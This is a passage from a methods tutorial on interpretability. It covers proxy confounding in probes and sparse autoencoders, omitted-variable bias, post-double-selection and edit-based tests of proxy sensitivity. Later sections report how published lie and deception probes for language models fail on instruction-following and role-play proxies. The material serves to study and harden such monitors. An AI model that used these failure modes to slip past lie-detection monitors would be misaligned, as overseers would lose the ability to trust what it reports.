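A wider autoencoder is more prone to a different fault, called absorption. For example, a feature for American cities may fail to respond to New York because a separate New York feature responds instead. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity does not eliminate absorption. A feature with such gaps can correlate less with the target than the concept it seems to represent does.

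*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another problem. If two properties often occur together, an autoencoder can use fewer active features by learning the combination, such as "red triangle", instead of "red" and "triangle" separately. An autoencoder for the essay grader might learn a feature for "long and well argued". An analyst who read the examples that activate this feature most strongly would see good arguments and could easily mistake the feature for the target concept.

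Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how well such methods separate concepts when the right answer is known. They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could set the correlation between two of the labels, for example by making most science sentences positive. They ran the sentences through two small language models and compared autoencoder features with supervised probes.

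The probes matched the true labels better than the autoencoder features did, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation reached about 0.9. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach full accuracy. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concept to look for. Autoencoder features are therefore more useful for finding candidate proxies than for testing them.

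They also amplified the feature that best matched each concept and measured the change in the model's final layer. In Gemma-2-2B, with a standard autoencoder and a correlation of only 0.1, the effect on the intended concept averaged a quarter of the combined effect on the others. A feature that looks specific to one concept when observed can therefore affect several when changed. The sentences were artificial and covered only four concepts, so these figures may not hold for ordinary text.

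### Candidates to strike off

Some variables correlate with the target because they are consequences of it, and controlling for them can create an error where there was none.

A *mediator* lies on the causal path from the target to the output. Suppose a grader writes a comment on each essay and bases the grade entirely on how favourable the comment is. Better arguments get more favourable comments. If the analyst adds the comment's favourability to the regression, the coefficient on argument quality falls to 0, even though the grader rewards better arguments through the comment. Activations in the grader's later layers are bad controls for the same reason.

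Length is a harder case because a better argument may take more words. Whether to control for length depends on the claim. To test whether the grader uses argument, the analyst has to hold length fixed. But a school that wants to know how much a course in argument would raise its pupils' grades should not control for length, because the course would raise grades partly by making essays longer.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Suppose for a moment that argument and length are uncorrelated, that the grade equals length, and that the dataset also contains a teacher's overall mark, which equals argument plus length. Then

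grade = length = overall mark − argument

A regression of the grade on argument and the overall mark fits perfectly, with coefficients of −1 on argument and +1 on the overall mark. The analyst would conclude that the grader punishes good argument. If the regression leaves out the overall mark, the coefficient on argument is 0, which is correct.

Selecting cases can cause a similar problem even if nobody adds a variable. If the dataset includes only essays with an above-average overall mark, argument and length correlate at about −0.47 (assuming both are normally distributed), because a short essay needed a good argument to be included.

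Statistical selection cannot catch these mistakes. The overall mark correlates at 0.71 with both argument and the grade, so a selection method would pick it early. The analyst has to remove such variables beforehand by reasoning about which variables cause which. For claims about use, simple properties of the input text are usually safe controls, but ratings that combine several properties and anything the model computes from the text are not.

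### Which data to measure the correlations in

An analyst may deal with four sets of data, and a correlation between the target and a proxy has different consequences in each.

| Data | Consequence of a strong correlation there |
|---|---|
| The model's training data | The model may have learned the proxy in place of the target |
| The probe's training data | The probe may have learned to read the proxy |
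| The auditing dataset | An analysis that omits the proxy will credit the proxy's effect to the target |
| Deployment | A monitor that relies on the proxy will work for as long as the correlation lasts |

The slope d in the omitted-variable formula is calculated from the auditing dataset, so the size of the bias depends on that dataset alone. The bias can be large even if the correlation was absent from the model's training data, as with the lens artefact in the audits by Rane and colleagues. A correlation of 0.8 in the training data and 0 in the auditing dataset puts the analyst in a much better position, because the audit can show whether the model learned the proxy.

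Developers often do not publish a language model's training data. In that case, the analyst can roughly estimate the correlation from similar public text.

Analysts often split one labelled dataset at random, train the probe on one part and test it on the other. Both parts then have the same correlations, apart from chance differences, so a good test score cannot show that the probe avoided the proxy.

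In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, probes kept their quality until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.5, and then got worse. The running example's correlation of 0.8 is well past that point. One type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between paired sentences, held steady even at a correlation of 1. The 0.5 figure comes from two small models, so correlations below it are still worth checking.

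### Why screening on the output alone fails

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects after Selection amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, show that keeping only the candidates that visibly affect the output can give badly misleading results, even with a single candidate. To shorten a long list this way, the analyst regresses the grade on argument and the candidates, drops the candidates that are not statistically significant, and runs the regression again.

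Suppose the analyst has 500 essays, and length and argument correlate at 0.8 as before. This time the grader barely rewards length. One standard deviation of length adds 0.1 to the grade, argument adds nothing, and the rest is noise with a variance of 1. (A network's output may contain no randomness, but everything that the regression leaves out acts as noise.) In the regression with both variables,

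standard error for length = 1 / √(500 × 0.36) ≈ 0.075

t-value for length = 0.1 / 0.075 ≈ 1.3

The usual threshold is 1.96, so the analyst drops length. Argument then gets a coefficient of about 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Its standard error in the short regression is 1/√500, or about 0.045, so the bias is about 1.8 standard errors. This raises the test's false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 43%.

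The effect of length was too small to detect but large enough to mislead. With r for the correlation between target and candidate, the general relation is

bias in standard errors = t-value of the dropped candidate × r / √(1 − r²)

The last factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.8 and 3.0 at 0.95. At 0.95, dropping a candidate whose t-value of 1.9 falls just below the threshold leaves a bias of almost six standard errors.

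A larger sample moves the problem to smaller effects. With 5,000 essays, an effect of 0.1 is easy to detect, but an effect of about 0.03 has the same t-value of 1.3 as before, and dropping that variable again leaves a bias of 1.8 standard errors. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2013), in the *Supplementary Appendix* to that paper, use a stricter threshold that rises slowly with the sample size and is about 3.1 for 500 cases. They prove that if the candidate's effect is slightly too small to pass at every sample size, the bias, measured in standard errors, can grow without limit as the sample grows.

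### Post-double-selection

Belloni and colleagues solve this with a three-step method that screens candidate variables twice, once against each of the two variables whose relationship is being estimated. They mostly screen with the *lasso*, a form of least squares that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

1. Regress the variable of interest on all the candidates with the lasso, and note which get a nonzero coefficient.
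2. Regress the outcome on all the candidates with the lasso, leaving out the variable of interest, and again note which get a nonzero coefficient.
3. Regress the outcome on the variable of interest and on every candidate noted in either step, using ordinary least squares.

In work on models, the variable of interest is the target concept. The outcome is the model's output for claims that the model uses the concept, and an activation for claims that a layer encodes it. The first step does not involve the outcome, so an analyst who studies all 768 activations of a layer runs it only once and repeats only the other two steps for each activation.

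In the example with 500 essays, the first step is to regress argument on length, which gives a coefficient of 0.8 with a t-value of about 30. Length therefore stays in the final regression, however weak its effect on the grade seems. Argument's coefficient in that regression centres on the true value of 0, but its standard error is 0.075 instead of 0.045 because the variance inflation factor is high.

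The second step gives the analyst another chance to find an important variable, and including strong predictors of the outcome reduces the noise. The analyst drops a candidate only if it is weakly related to both the target and the outcome. With the threshold of 3.1 in both steps, dropping one candidate leaves a bias of at most about 0.4 standard errors.

Double selection can make an apparently clear effect too uncertain to interpret. Belloni and colleagues applied it to a study by the economists John Donohue and Steven Levitt, which had found that legal abortion reduced later crime in the American states. The original analysis had eight controls. Double selection selected eight to fourteen, depending on the type of crime, and the most important was the initial abortion rate. With these controls, the estimated effect of abortion became imprecise and could not be separated from the effect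 of some other lasting difference between the states. If the same happened with the essay grader, we could conclude only that the data are insufficient to separate the effect of argument from that of length, not that argument has no effect.

A fixed rule also limits the analyst's freedom to try different controls until the result looks right. *Variable Selection*, which applies the method to four published datasets, warns that researchers can misuse unnecessary covariates.

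### When double selection misses a proxy

A bias of 0.4 standard errors from one dropped candidate is tolerable, but several such biases can add up. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, show that this happens in samples of realistic size. Their example has the dimensions of one case from a study of elite colleges, with 14,238 people and 384 candidate controls. The bias could be at least 0.27 times the estimate's standard deviation if only one control mattered, and at least 2.4 times if ten did, which is enough to make a standard confidence interval useless.

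They also simulated 500 cases with 200 candidate variables, five of which affected both the outcome and the variable of interest. The variable of interest had no true effect on the outcome. The results depended on how much of the variance in the variable of interest those five explained.

| Variance explained by the five | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50% | The lasso found all five, and the estimates were accurate |
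| 30% | It found some of them, and the estimates were clearly biased |
| 10% | It usually found none, and the estimates were clearly biased |
| 1% | It usually found none, but the bias was small |

The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the bias in the last two rows. With none of the five variables in the regression, the coefficient centres on 0.10 in one case and 0.01 in the other, with a standard error of about 0.045 in both. Moderately strong proxies are the dangerous ones because the lasso can miss them, and omitting them still biases the coefficient enough to matter.

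This does not contradict the proofs by Belloni and colleagues, which apply as the sample size grows without limit. Wüthrich and Zhu suggest raising the lasso's penalty in both steps and checking whether the estimate changes. If it does not, the method is probably reliable. Lowering the penalty to select more controls did not work in general and sometimes performed poorly.

If the estimate changes and there are fewer candidates than cases, Wüthrich and Zhu suggest using ordinary least squares with all the candidates and standard errors designed for many controls. The resulting confidence intervals were somewhat wider but had close to the stated coverage in all their simulations. An analyst with 2,000 scored essays and 40 candidate proxies can do this from the start and has little reason to select among them. Selection is more useful when the candidates are thousands of autoencoder features.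 Even then, Wüthrich and Zhu recommend adding the controls that prior knowledge suggests, so an analyst who suspects that length matters should include it even if the lasso doesn't select it.

### What the lasso's choices say about a sparse probe

A *sparse probe* predicts a concept from only a few activations or autoencoder features, which researchers often choose with the lasso. The selected variables may not be where the model represents the concept.

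Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) give a reason for caution when screening variables. They randomly divided 51,808 American homes into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a separate lasso to each, with the same penalty, to predict home values from 150 characteristics. Accuracy was roughly the same in all ten groups. Each lasso left more than half of the variables unused, but the unused ones differed from group to group, with few stable patterns.

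When predictors are correlated, the variables selected can depend on small chance differences in the sample. A home's floor area and its number of rooms carry much of the same information, so a formula can predict price similarly well with either one. A zero coefficient on the number of rooms therefore does not show that rooms are irrelevant to the price. Ordinary least squares would show this uncertainty as large standard errors, but a list of selected variables does not show it.

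If two activations both carry information about essay length, a sparse probe may use one and give the other a weight of zero. The zero means only that, with the first activation already in the probe, the second improved the fit too little to offset the sparsity penalty. Training on another sample of essays could reverse the choice without changing the probe's accuracy, so stable accuracy is not evidence that the selected activations matter more than the ones left out.

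Refitting the probe on many random subsamples reveals the instability, but keeping only the activations that appear in most of the fits can discard good proxies. Faletto and Bien (2022) prove in *Cluster Stability Selection* that when the data contain two almost equally good proxies for a hidden variable, the lasso tends to select either one with equal probability. With ten proxies, each appears in about a tenth of the fits. In one simulation, the ten best predictors ranked below many weaker variables that had no close substitutes, and a rule requiring a variable to appear in half of the fits would have discarded all ten.

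Their remedy is to group highly correlated variables first and count how often the lasso selects at least one member of each group. For a sparse probe, the analyst would report that a group of activations predicts argument quality. This is less specific than naming one activation but more likely to hold up in new data.

### Association and influence

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) gives a formal test for whether a model that does not take a protected attribute such as race as an input still uses a proxy for it. Part of the model's computation counts as a proxy only if it is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output.

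For a linear model, they look at *components*. A component is a sum of the model's terms in which each term counts fully, partly or not at all. With C for the component, Z for the protected attribute and Y for the model's output,

association = cov(C, Z)² / (var(C) × var(Z))

influence = var(C) / var(Y)

Association is the squared correlation. In the running example, argument takes the place of the protected attribute and length is the component. Length has an association of 0.64 and an influence of 1, so it passes both parts. If neat spelling also went with good argument but the grader gave it no weight, it would not be a proxy for argument because it would have no influence. A random bonus added to each grade would have influence, but it would not be a proxy either because it would have no association with argument.

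The two-part test requires a candidate to pass both screens, while double selection keeps one that passes either. The two-part test matches the two conditions for omitted-variable bias, so it correctly describes a proxy that matters. Yeom and colleagues could read the influence directly from their model's coefficients. An analyst who estimates an effect from a sample may fail to detect it, as with the t-value of 1.3, and requiring candidates to pass both screens would then drop the variables that cause the bias. The analyst should therefore keep candidates that pass either screen as controls, but call something a proxy that the model uses only if it passes both.

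Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. But low thresholds produce false alarms. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) compares four definitions of proxy use and warns that each may be too sensitive in practice, because some learning algorithms give a little weight to any feature slightly associated with the outcome. Testing many candidates leads to more false alarms. The paper recommends ranking the candidates by how much the model uses them and examining the most heavily used first.

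### Dependence that pairwise correlations miss

Yeom and colleagues also found that checking candidates one at a time is not enough. They trained a linear model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic variables, and measured race as the difference between the black and white shares of each community's population. The strongest single variable had an association of 0.73 with this measure, but a component built from 58 variables reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. A table of correlations for individual variables would have understated how well the model's inputs could stand in for race.

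Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied far more than the model's output. Other terms in the model cancelled most of that variation. Allowing the model to use any one variable freely made little difference to the search, because related variables formed proxies nearly as strong.

To check for joint dependence, the analyst can regress the target on all the candidate variables together and measure how well they predict it on held-out data. If the target is argument quality and the candidates predict it almost perfectly, the analyst cannot tell from this dataset whether the model uses argument quality or some combination of the candidates.

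A linear regression can still miss some combinations. Suppose the target concept is whether a chatbot agrees with its user, and the candidates are whether the user said yes and whether the chatbot said yes. Together, the two candidates completely determine agreement. But if the user and the chatbot each say yes half the time, independently, agreement has zero correlation with either candidate, and a linear regression on both explains none of the variation in agreement. A more flexible method, such as a decision tree, would find the dependence, as would a linear regression that includes the product of the two candidates as an extra term.

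## Checking whether a probe's score follows the proxy

If essay length is a possible proxy for argument quality, the analyst can test whether a particular probe follows length. A good score on held-out essays doesn't show whether the probe does this, so the test needs short essays with strong arguments and long essays with weak ones, or pairs of essays that differ only in length.

### How a proxy gets into a concept direction

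Suppose that T and P are now yes-or-no labels, coded as +1 and −1. Half of the essays are well argued (T = +1), half are long (P = +1), and the labels have a correlation of r. At r = 0.8 they agree on 90% of essays. (The earlier figure of 80% came from splitting two continuous variables at their midpoints, which lowers the correlation between the resulting labels to about 0.6.)

A layer of the grader encodes both labels:

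x = aT + bP + noise

Here x is the vector of activations for an essay, and a and b are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. The noise is unrelated to T and P and has variance s² in every direction. This layer does encode argument, so an analyst would hope to find the direction a.

The simplest concept direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Among well-argued essays, the average of T is 1 and the average of P is r, because 90% of these essays are long and 10% are short. Among badly argued essays, the averages are −1 and −r. The difference is

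(a + rb) − (−a − rb) = 2(a + rb)

At r = 0.8, the direction contains 0.8 units of length for every unit of argument. This follows from the omitted-variable formula, because comparing class averages amounts to regressing the activations on T alone. The resulting direction therefore includes the omitted effect b multiplied by the slope of P on T, which is r.

### Why a noisy target makes the probe lean on the proxy

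A least-squares probe allows for the correlation between the two signals. It has two useful readings of each essay, one along a and one along b:

u = T + noise

v = P + noise

Each reading has a variance of 1 + s², and their covariance is r. Their covariances with T are 1 and r. Solving the least-squares equations gives u a weight proportional to 1 + s² − r², and v a weight proportional to rs². The weight on the proxy relative to the target is therefore

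r × s² / (1 + s² − r²)

With r = 0.8 and s² = 0.5, this is 0.4/0.86, or 0.47. It is 0 when there is no noise and approaches r as the noise increases.

Noise can leave an essay with a reading for argument near zero. Length can then improve the probe's prediction, since most long essays are well argued. Without noise, u would equal T exactly and v would add nothing.

The two signals may also be unequally noisy. With s_T² for the noise variance in the target's reading and s_P² for that in the proxy's, the relative weight becomes

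r × s_T² / (1 + s_P² − r²)

If the layer records length exactly and argument with a noise variance of 0.5, the relative weight is 0.4/0.36, or about 1.1, so the probe follows length more than argument. I expect this to be common, because a network can represent a text's length much more easily than the quality of its argument.

The next table returns to equal noise of 0.5 and compares three readouts, assuming that the noise is normally distributed.

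| Readout | Weight on P relative to T | Accuracy, all essays | Where T and P agree | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument direction only | 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Least squares | 0.47 | 95% | 97% | 75% |
| Difference of class means | 0.8 | 94% | 98% | 59% |

An analyst who chose by overall accuracy would reject the only readout that ignores length. The other two are more accurate overall because length indicates the right answer for 90% of the essays.

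The second column also gives each readout's *proxy sensitivity*, which is how far the score moves when only the proxy changes, relative to the score gap between the target's classes. The analyst should measure that gap on essays in which T and P are uncorrelated. In the correlated essays, length also widens the gap, which would make the least-squares probe's sensitivity appear to be only 0.34.

### Decoding a concept that is absent

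If the layer holds only length, as in the running example, a probe for argument can still classify 90% of these essays correctly, but it will be wrong about every essay where the labels differ.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They trained a model to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, using only sentence pairs without negation words such as "no" and "never". They then trained probes to detect negation from the model's activations. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's data, the probe did no better than guessing, which is good evidence that negation could not be linearly decoded from the activations. As they raised the correlation, the probe's accuracy rose too, because it could use contradiction to predict negation.

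Kumar and colleagues also proved that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the target's own features are enough to classify every training example correctly. The theorem covers max-margin probes, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on linearly separable data. A max-margin probe will use the correlated feature if that feature gives the right answer for the examples closest to the boundary based on the target alone.

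Four essays are enough to show how this happens.

| Essay | Argument activation | Length activation |
|---|---|---|
| Well argued, long | +1 | +1 |
| Badly argued, short | −1 | −1 |
| Very well argued, short | +3 | −1 |
| Very badly argued, long | −3 | +1 |

A probe that uses only the argument activation and a probe that weights argument and length equally both classify all four essays correctly. The nearest essays are at a distance of 1 from the first probe's boundary, while every essay is at a distance of 2/√2, or about 1.41, from the second's. The max-margin probe therefore weights length as heavily as argument. It gives a score of 0 to a new essay that is short and well argued, with activations of +1 for argument and −1 for length, so it cannot classify that essay.

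Perfect training accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a probe doesn't rely on the proxy. The result assumes a fixed representation with separate features for the two concepts, which should make it easy to train a probe that uses only the target concept.

### Probes trained without the target

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately trained probes for objects using only images that did not contain those objects. They worked with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 148 object concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they first trained an ordinary probe and collected images that it wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe to separate those false positives from other images without the object.

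Across the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes classified an average of 81% of test images correctly, and the deliberately wrong ones classified 74% correctly. Guessing would get 50%. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

Part of that similarity arises because the first probe selected the second probe's training images. The false positives for "horse" may also include cows, which share real features with horses. The comparison therefore shows that a probe can score well without being trained on any examples of its target, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy is due to proxies.

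In a second, more direct test, the researchers replaced the background of each test image with a random one that did not contain the concept. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Probes trained to match the outline of the object started lower, at 63%, but fell only to 59%. Altered images can look unnatural, which may account for some of the drop, but the ordinary probes clearly depended on the background.

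### Which of two correlated features the probe follows

If T and P always agree in the training data, nothing in the labels favours one over the other. For the difference of class means, the outcome then depends on how strongly each one moves the activations. Suppose that

x = αaT + βbP + noise

where α and β are the sizes of the two effects. The direction is proportional to αa + rβb, and the average score of a well-argued short essay is α² − rβ². At r = 1, the probe misclassifies such essays more often than not whenever β is larger than α. At r = 0.8, it does so once β is more than about 1.12 times α.

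Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, fit this account. The researchers tested 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text, including its language, its formality and whether it contained a lie. For each pair, they trained classifiers on passages that had both features or neither, such as Spanish code and English prose, then tested them on passages that had only one, such as Spanish prose and English code.

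A single number for each feature, its *feature strength*, predicted most of the results. The difference between two features' strengths estimated how firmly a classifier would follow one over the other. For linear probes, strengths estimated from the other pairs correctly predicted the winning feature in a left-out pair 96.5% of the time. A feature's strength for a probe was close to a measure of how far the feature moved the average activations, as the formula suggests.

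Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. The ranking of features for probes was almost the same in four other models. A probe for lying that is trained on data where the lies also differ in style will therefore probably learn the style. Naming the intended feature in an instruction before each passage hardly helped the probes, although it often helped when the experimenters fine-tuned the whole model. The experiments were exploratory and AI agents did much of the work, so some details may be wrong.

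### Editing only the proxy

The most direct test is to change the proxy in the input, keep the target fixed, and measure how far the probe's score moves. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Ayal Klein ran this test on probes for two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model and setting, Klein trained 70 standard probes that differed in layer and fitting method, each on three samples of data. In the main condition, the target and proxy labels agreed in 90% of the training cases, as in the example above.

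There were four settings:

- In restaurant reviews, the target was the writer's opinion of the service and the proxy was the opinion of the food. People had rewritten the reviews to change one opinion and keep the other.
- In biographies of surgeons and nurses, the target was the occupation and the proxy was gender. A language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names.
- In Amazon reviews, the target was negative sentiment and the proxy was the presence of negation words. An edit might replace "doesn't work" with "fails".
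- In the same Amazon reviews, the second proxy was the first person. An edit might turn "Would recommend" into "I would recommend".

Two other language models then judged the edits without being told which text was the original. Klein used only the edits that both models accepted, which ranged from 41% of the food edits to 93% of the gender edits. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to test whether any rewording would move the scores as much as the real edits did. The typical placebo edit moved the score by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between the target's classes.

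The table includes only probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and the best AUCs were between 0.966 and 0.998.

| Target and proxy | Proxy sensitivity, Qwen | Proxy sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
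| Sentiment and first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

For the worst service probe, rewriting the remarks about food moved the score 83% of the way from one class of service to the other. AUC alone would give an analyst no reason to prefer one of these probes to another.

A probe's score can depend heavily on a proxy even when its AUC is perfect. For example, a probe might add 1 to an essay's score if it is well argued and 0.9 if it is long. A well-argued short essay then scores 1, and a badly argued long one scores 0.9. Every well-argued essay scores above every badly argued one, so the AUC is 1, although length affects the score almost as much as argument does.

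More accurate probes were not consistently more or less sensitive to the proxy. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUC and proxy sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for service and food to +0.38 for occupation and gender, both on Gemma.

Checking that the score responds to the target is also not enough, because the score can follow the proxy too. When the edits changed the opinion of the service, every near-best probe's score moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, close to the ideal of 1. When they changed the opinion of the food, the same probes' scores moved by −0.10 to 0.89 of the gap.

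Editing a text to change the proxy can also change its meaning or garble it. Klein had two other language models read 100 of the accepted Amazon edits, and they judged that 12% to 22% of the negation edits changed the opinion or a fact, or broke the text. Some proxies cannot be changed without changing the meaning. In a test on toxic comments, swapping the named religious or sexual group often changed the claim itself, so the judges rejected most of the edits. For the essay grader, padding would add length, but bad padding might also make the argument worse.

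### Testing where target and proxy disagree

When clean edits are impossible, the analyst can still use existing cases in which the target and the proxy disagree. Kumar and colleagues define a *spuriousness score* for this. It compares a probe's accuracy on those cases with that of a clean probe, trained on cases where the proxy doesn't vary:

spuriousness = |1 − (probe's accuracy / clean probe's accuracy)|

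In the earlier table, the least-squares probe gets 1 − 0.75/0.92, or 0.18, and the difference of class means gets 0.36.

A test of this kind revealed serious faults in probes for lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected eight published probes for truth, lies or deception, and adapted one of them to chat. It counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the model was playing a character who believed the statement.

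One suspected proxy was whether an answer followed instructions. To test this on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, the researchers used questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. They put the correct answer in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUC below 0.4 on this test, where guessing gives 0.5. Those probes usually rated the wrong answers as more truthful than the correct ones.

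The exception scored 0.956, but it was not a good lie detector. On another test, where a character privately held a false belief, it scored 0.000, ranking every false answer above every true one. A high score on disagreeing cases can come from a probe that follows the proxy with its sign reversed. If P is always the opposite of T in the test set, then −P identifies T perfectly, so the analyst also has to check cases where P and T agree.

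The researchers also tested the probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. When the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a character prompt, most probes had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But in that setup, the label could be predicted from the prompt alone. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, the AUC of one probe, which relied on asking the model whether it had just lied, fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

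### Training on decorrelated data

The derivation suggests training the probe on data in which T and P are uncorrelated. When r = 0, the difference of class means points along a, and the least-squares probe gives the proxy no weight, no matter how noisy the target is.

Klein's results mostly support this. When the labels agreed in half of the training cases, the near-best probes for occupation and for sentiment had average sensitivities within 0.08 of zero. Training data also mattered more than any natural link between target and proxy. In ordinary Amazon reviews, negation is more than twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. But under the same artificial correlation, probes relied more on the first person than on negation.

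The choice of training data matters for deception probes too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the choice of the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in the training data explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Time spent on the data will therefore probably improve a probe more than time spent on choosing the layer.

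Decorrelated data did not solve the problem completely for service and food. On Qwen, the near-best probes still had sensitivities of 0.02 to 0.28. One reason is that the two directions may not be at right angles. If the cosine of the angle between a and b is q, the difference of class means has a proxy sensitivity of

(q + r) / (1 + qr)

When r is 0, this equals q. The measured directions for service and food had cosines between 0.65 and 0.83, and Klein used this overlap to predict the food sensitivity of the difference-of-means probes with an average error of 0.11. A least-squares or logistic probe can correct for the overlap, at least when the noise is low.

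The average shift can also be small because individual shifts in opposite directions cancel out. For the service probes trained on decorrelated data, the typical average shift was 0.07, but the typical size of an individual shift was 0.25. Rewriting the food remarks still changed the scores of individual reviews a good deal, raising some and lowering others. The size of individual shifts is the relevant figure for someone who uses a probe to judge individual cases.

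Decorrelated training is older than these studies. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues built on a method that retrains only a classifier's last layer on data where the misleading correlation no longer holds. They used it to measure how much information about the intended features a classifier's representation contained, even if the original classifier had relied on something else.

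Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with instructions to answer wrongly to the training data for a lie-detection probe. Each question appeared with both the right and the wrong answer, labelled by truth. This separated truth from obedience, and also from likelihood, because the model assigned the wrong answer a high probability. On the obedience test, the new probe reached an AUC of 1.000, against 0.105 for the most similar earlier probe. The new probe was trained to pass such tests, so its better performance on the character tests is more informative. When both answers were tested after the same character prompt, its AUC was 0.976, against 0.885 for the earlier probe.

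The number of disagreeing cases needed depends on how the probe is fitted. Mueller and colleagues point out that even a couple of examples in which one concept is present without the other can in theory be enough to separate them. But when the probe is the difference of class means, one exception in 100 cases only lowers r from 1 to 0.98 and leaves the direction almost unchanged. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that more training data made ordinary classifier probes more accurate, but not probes based on averaging.

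In the experiments with 37 features, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the training data. Some experiments added only one of the two missing combinations, which for essays would mean adding short, well-argued ones but no long, badly argued ones. The classifiers then handled the other combination correctly in 69% of pairs. Most failures involved a much stronger proxy, and most involved safety behaviours such as lying, so it is safer to include both combinations.

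If the target and proxy labels agree on 90% of 2,000 essays, they disagree on only about 200. Discarding essays on which they agree until the labels are uncorrelated would leave about 400. Writing more essays on which they disagree keeps the rest of the data, but the new essays should not share another distinguishing feature, such as an author or topic.

### Choosing among probes that already exist

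Sometimes the training data is fixed, and the analyst can only choose among several probes. Klein compared ways to make this choice using a separate development set labeled for the proxy. None of these methods needed edited texts.

Choosing the probe with the highest AUC on cases where the target and proxy disagree is better than the usual rule of choosing the one with the highest overall AUC. The table shows the resulting proxy sensitivity on Qwen under each rule. The last column shows the result of choosing by AUC on the disagreement cases from a larger set of probes, including some fitted after erasing the proxy from the activations.

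| Target and proxy | Highest AUC overall | Highest AUC on disagreeing cases | Same rule, with erasure available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Across both models, choosing probes by the disagreeing cases lowered the overall AUC by at most 0.012 on average, and by at most 0.007 with the erasure probes included. These losses are small for a probe meant to measure a concept. But the available probes limit the gain. When every probe for service depends heavily on food, even the best has a sensitivity of 0.54.

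Another rule was to choose, from the probes with nearly the best AUC, the one whose score least predicted the proxy among cases with the same target label. This rule was less reliable, and for sentiment and negation on Qwen it raised the sensitivity from 0.04 to 0.07. A score can predict negation within the negative reviews because those with negation words also express a stronger or weaker opinion, so some of this leakage may reflect differences in sentiment.

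All these rules require the analyst to name the proxy in advance. On Gemma 4, Google's newer model, the probe for whether the model has just lied was almost perfect on all three proxy tests by von Klinski and colleagues, but its AUC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Presumably, a proxy that nobody had named was responsible.

### A checklist for one named proxy

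1. Write down what the target label should be when target and proxy disagree. For a lie detector, this includes deciding whether a character's sincere false statement counts as a lie.
2. Label the proxy in the probe's training and test data, and calculate how often it agrees with the target. If both labels are balanced, 90% agreement means a correlation of 0.8.
3. Divide the test cases into the four combinations of target and proxy, and report accuracy for each. With few disagreeing cases, collect or write more before drawing a conclusion.
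4. Compare the accuracy on disagreeing cases with that of a probe trained where the proxy does not vary. A low figure for both may mean that those cases are simply harder.
5. Edit the proxy in both directions, for example by lengthening short essays and shortening long ones. Have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the edits check that the target has stayed the same.
6. Divide the change in score by the gap between the target's classes in decorrelated data. Report both the average change and the average size of the change.
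7. Make placebo edits that alter about as many words. Klein's were smaller than the rewrites of the restaurant reviews, so they were a weak control for that setting.
8. Edit the target while holding the proxy fixed. If the score barely moves, a low proxy sensitivity may only mean that the probe responds to very little.
9. If the probe fails, retrain it on data where target and proxy are uncorrelated, then repeat the tests on fresh cases. Run them again for each of the other proxies on the list.

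## Estimating correlated concepts together

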